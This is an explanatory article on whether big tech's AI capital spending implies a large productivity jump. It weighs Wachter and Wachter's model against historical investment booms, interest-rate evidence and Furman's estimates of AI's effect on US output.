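When the paper came out in June 2026, none of the five companies had published a spending forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter made their own from contracts and leases. Their 2027 forecast makes up 44% of the four-year total. The table shows how the implied jump changes if 2027 spending or another assumption turns out to be different. The figure for longer-lasting equipment comes from the paper, and the others are calculated from its model.

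| Assumption | Implied rise in productivity |
| --- | --- |
| Original figures | 2.7-fold |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
| Spending in 2027 is half the 2026 level | 2.0-fold |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Companies now accept a 10% return instead of 15% | 2.2-fold |
| Only half of the 2022 spending was for AI | 4.4-fold |

Even a collapse in 2027 would leave a large jump to explain, because the companies have already spent so much. Their 2026 spending is also running ahead of the forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, compared with the $690 billion forecast that Wachter and Wachter used for the same four companies.

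The calculation also assumes that the jump has already happened. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, Jessica Wachter described the companies as catching up with a boom that had essentially already occurred. But companies may be investing in the hope of a future boom. In the model, a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump next year justifies as much capital as a certain 2.7-fold jump. So we can't tell from the spending whether managers are confident of a moderate gain or gambling on a very large one.

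### Mistaken managers and rival companies

On the same call, Wachter acknowledged that "people could make mistakes". In the model, if the companies enlarged their capital 2.7-fold and productivity did not change, each dollar of capital would bring in about 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents of value it loses. According to the paper, if the boom fails to materialise, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

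The inference also fails if companies are spending to hold off rivals. In the earlier two-firm example, the break-even rule would wrongly imply that productivity had risen, although the market did not grow.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump remains large, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This accounts for companies that each expect to win the whole market, but not for a company that invests only to keep its existing customers, because the method still counts all of that company's spending as a sign of higher productivity.

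Companies can also spend too little, either because managers are cautious or because they hold back capacity to keep prices high. The true jump would then be larger than the estimate. But caution seems unlikely to be the main problem when capital expenditure has more than tripled in two years.

### Railways and telecoms

Earlier investment booms show that a technology can succeed while many of its investors lose money. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, partly because of the railways. Yet after a financial panic in 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, though the trains mostly kept running under new owners.

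Railway companies eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, but Wachter and Wachter point out that this happened decades after the boom, when cars and motorways had taken the traffic. They argue that the abandonment, though often cited as proof of waste, doesn't show that building the railways was a mistake, since the track had been useful for a long time.

The telecoms boom of the 1990s followed a similar pattern, and shareholders' returns depended heavily on when they bought. The economist Dean Baker notes in *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy* that people who bought a broad share index in 1996 did well, while those who bought near the peak in 2000 did not, although the economy grew strongly.

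A failed AI boom would leave less behind than a failed railway or cable boom. Capital that loses 25% of its value a year keeps only 24% of it after five years, whereas a railway or a cable can work for decades. About a third of the cost of an AI data centre goes on the building and its power supply, which last much longer than the chips. These could still be useful after the boom failed, but their new owners would soon have to buy new chips.

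More money is also at stake. Wachter and Wachter put telecoms investment at about 1.5% of US output at its peak and the five companies' 2026 spending at 2.4%, though some of the companies' spending is abroad. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032.

### If expectations fall

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, discussed this danger in its 2026 Annual Economic Report. According to *The AI Capital Strain*, the BIS estimated that the five largest cloud companies would spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. The BIS accepted that AI has economic value but warned that a boom built on very high expectations becomes vulnerable when spending outpaces proven returns.

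Debt makes such disappointments worse. If a company builds a $100 million data centre with $80 million of borrowed money, a 20% fall in its value wipes out the owners' $20 million. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies are increasingly financing data centres through debt structures that hide the real risk.

Share prices are also sensitive to expected dividend growth. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a total return of about 8% after inflation, so investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. If they expected 6% instead, dividends would have to be worth 2.06% of share prices to give them the same return, so share prices would fall by almost half.

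That overstates the danger, because companies also return money by buying back their own shares. If dividends and buybacks together came to 3% of share prices, the same disappointment would cut prices by a quarter, which is still a large loss for a fairly small change in expectations.

### What interest rates suggest

Share prices are an unreliable guide to what investors expect from AI, because faster growth would raise future profits but could also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) instead.

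People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to save too. Either belief should therefore push real interest rates up. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + m + γ × g,

where ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in Jones's calculation. If ρ is 1%, m is zero, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, it would be 31%.

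Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-protected government bonds from four countries and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. When they first published the argument online, rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

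Low rates are weaker evidence than this suggests, because rates rise only a little when investors think transformative AI is possible but unlikely. At an interest rate of 3%, a bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years costs $41 today. Suppose a buyer thinks that by then she may be dead, or so rich that $100 means nothing to her. She will pay less for the bond in proportion to that chance, and the interest rate rises as follows.

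| Chance that the payment is worthless to her | Price today | Real interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37 | 3.4% |
| 25% | $31 | 4.0% |
| 50% | $21 | 5.4% |

A 10% chance of either outcome raises the rate by less than half a percentage point, an effect that other influences on interest rates could easily hide. Interest rates can therefore rule out a widespread belief that transformative AI is nearly certain, but not a widespread belief that it is quite possible.

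Another objection, from the Marginal Revolution economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brought expensive new treatments that added decades to people's lives, some people might save more to afford them.

Uncertainty also encourages saving. In one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, where AI dominates the economy, long-run growth averages about 7% a year. But the real interest rate rises only from about 3.6% to 4.2%, because people save in case the growth doesn't come. By this reasoning, moderate interest rates are compatible with the expectations behind today's investment.

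Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* reports that the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010. But AI is only one possible cause. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real rates jumping after new American tariffs and after the start of the war with Iran. The same blog's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the rise to government borrowing and a loss of trust in economic policy.

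Interest rates have usually fallen rather than risen after news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 releases of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by over 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

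The simplest reading is that investors took each release as a sign of slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. It would be odd if good news about AI progress meant slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth would also make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron, uses this last point to argue that falling yields don't necessarily mean investors expect slower growth.

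The effect also seems to depend on whether the model is open or closed. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. Andrews and Farboodi report that its latest version finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open-weight ones. None of these studies can show how much growth investors expect, but they do suggest that investors outside the technology industry take AI seriously enough to change what they pay for government bonds.

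### What the US economy has gained so far

Investors' expectations can be wrong, so it helps to compare them with what AI has already added to the economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to make this comparison. It estimates that the data centre boom had raised US output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

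The effect on American output is small because Americans import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of output above its earlier trend, but imports made up about one percentage point of that, so only about 0.3 points added to American production. Higher interest rates have also held back other investment, such as housing.

The rise in share prices added about as much again, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Together, the buildout and the share boom raised output by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman's simulation suggests that if both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. He warns that this result comes from just one model.

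An earlier calculation by Furman made the economy look far more dependent on AI. He found that without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (reported in Lichtenberg (2025), *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation removes the investment from the total but doesn't subtract the imports that came with it or allow for what people would have done with the money and workers instead, so the newer estimate better measures what the boom added.

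All of these figures measure the effect of building data centres and higher share prices, which would be the same if the chips turned out to be useless. The return on the investment depends on what AI then produces, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". American output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, which considers the data too limited to attribute the faster growth to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the recent increase probably comes from changes that began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI little or not at all.

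In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He thought perhaps a tenth of companies had learned to use AI well, while some others had become less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year as more companies learned to use it well. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same outlet that he saw no gain from AI in the figures for 2024 and 2025.

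Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario requires AI to add an average of 0.8 percentage points to annual growth from 2024 to 2030. The improvement Furman forecasts would be enough if it came soon and AI caused most of it. But Wachter and Wachter assume that the productivity jump came before 2024, and describe it as "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". The longer the gains take to appear, the more likely it is that the companies were investing in the hope of a jump that had not yet happened.
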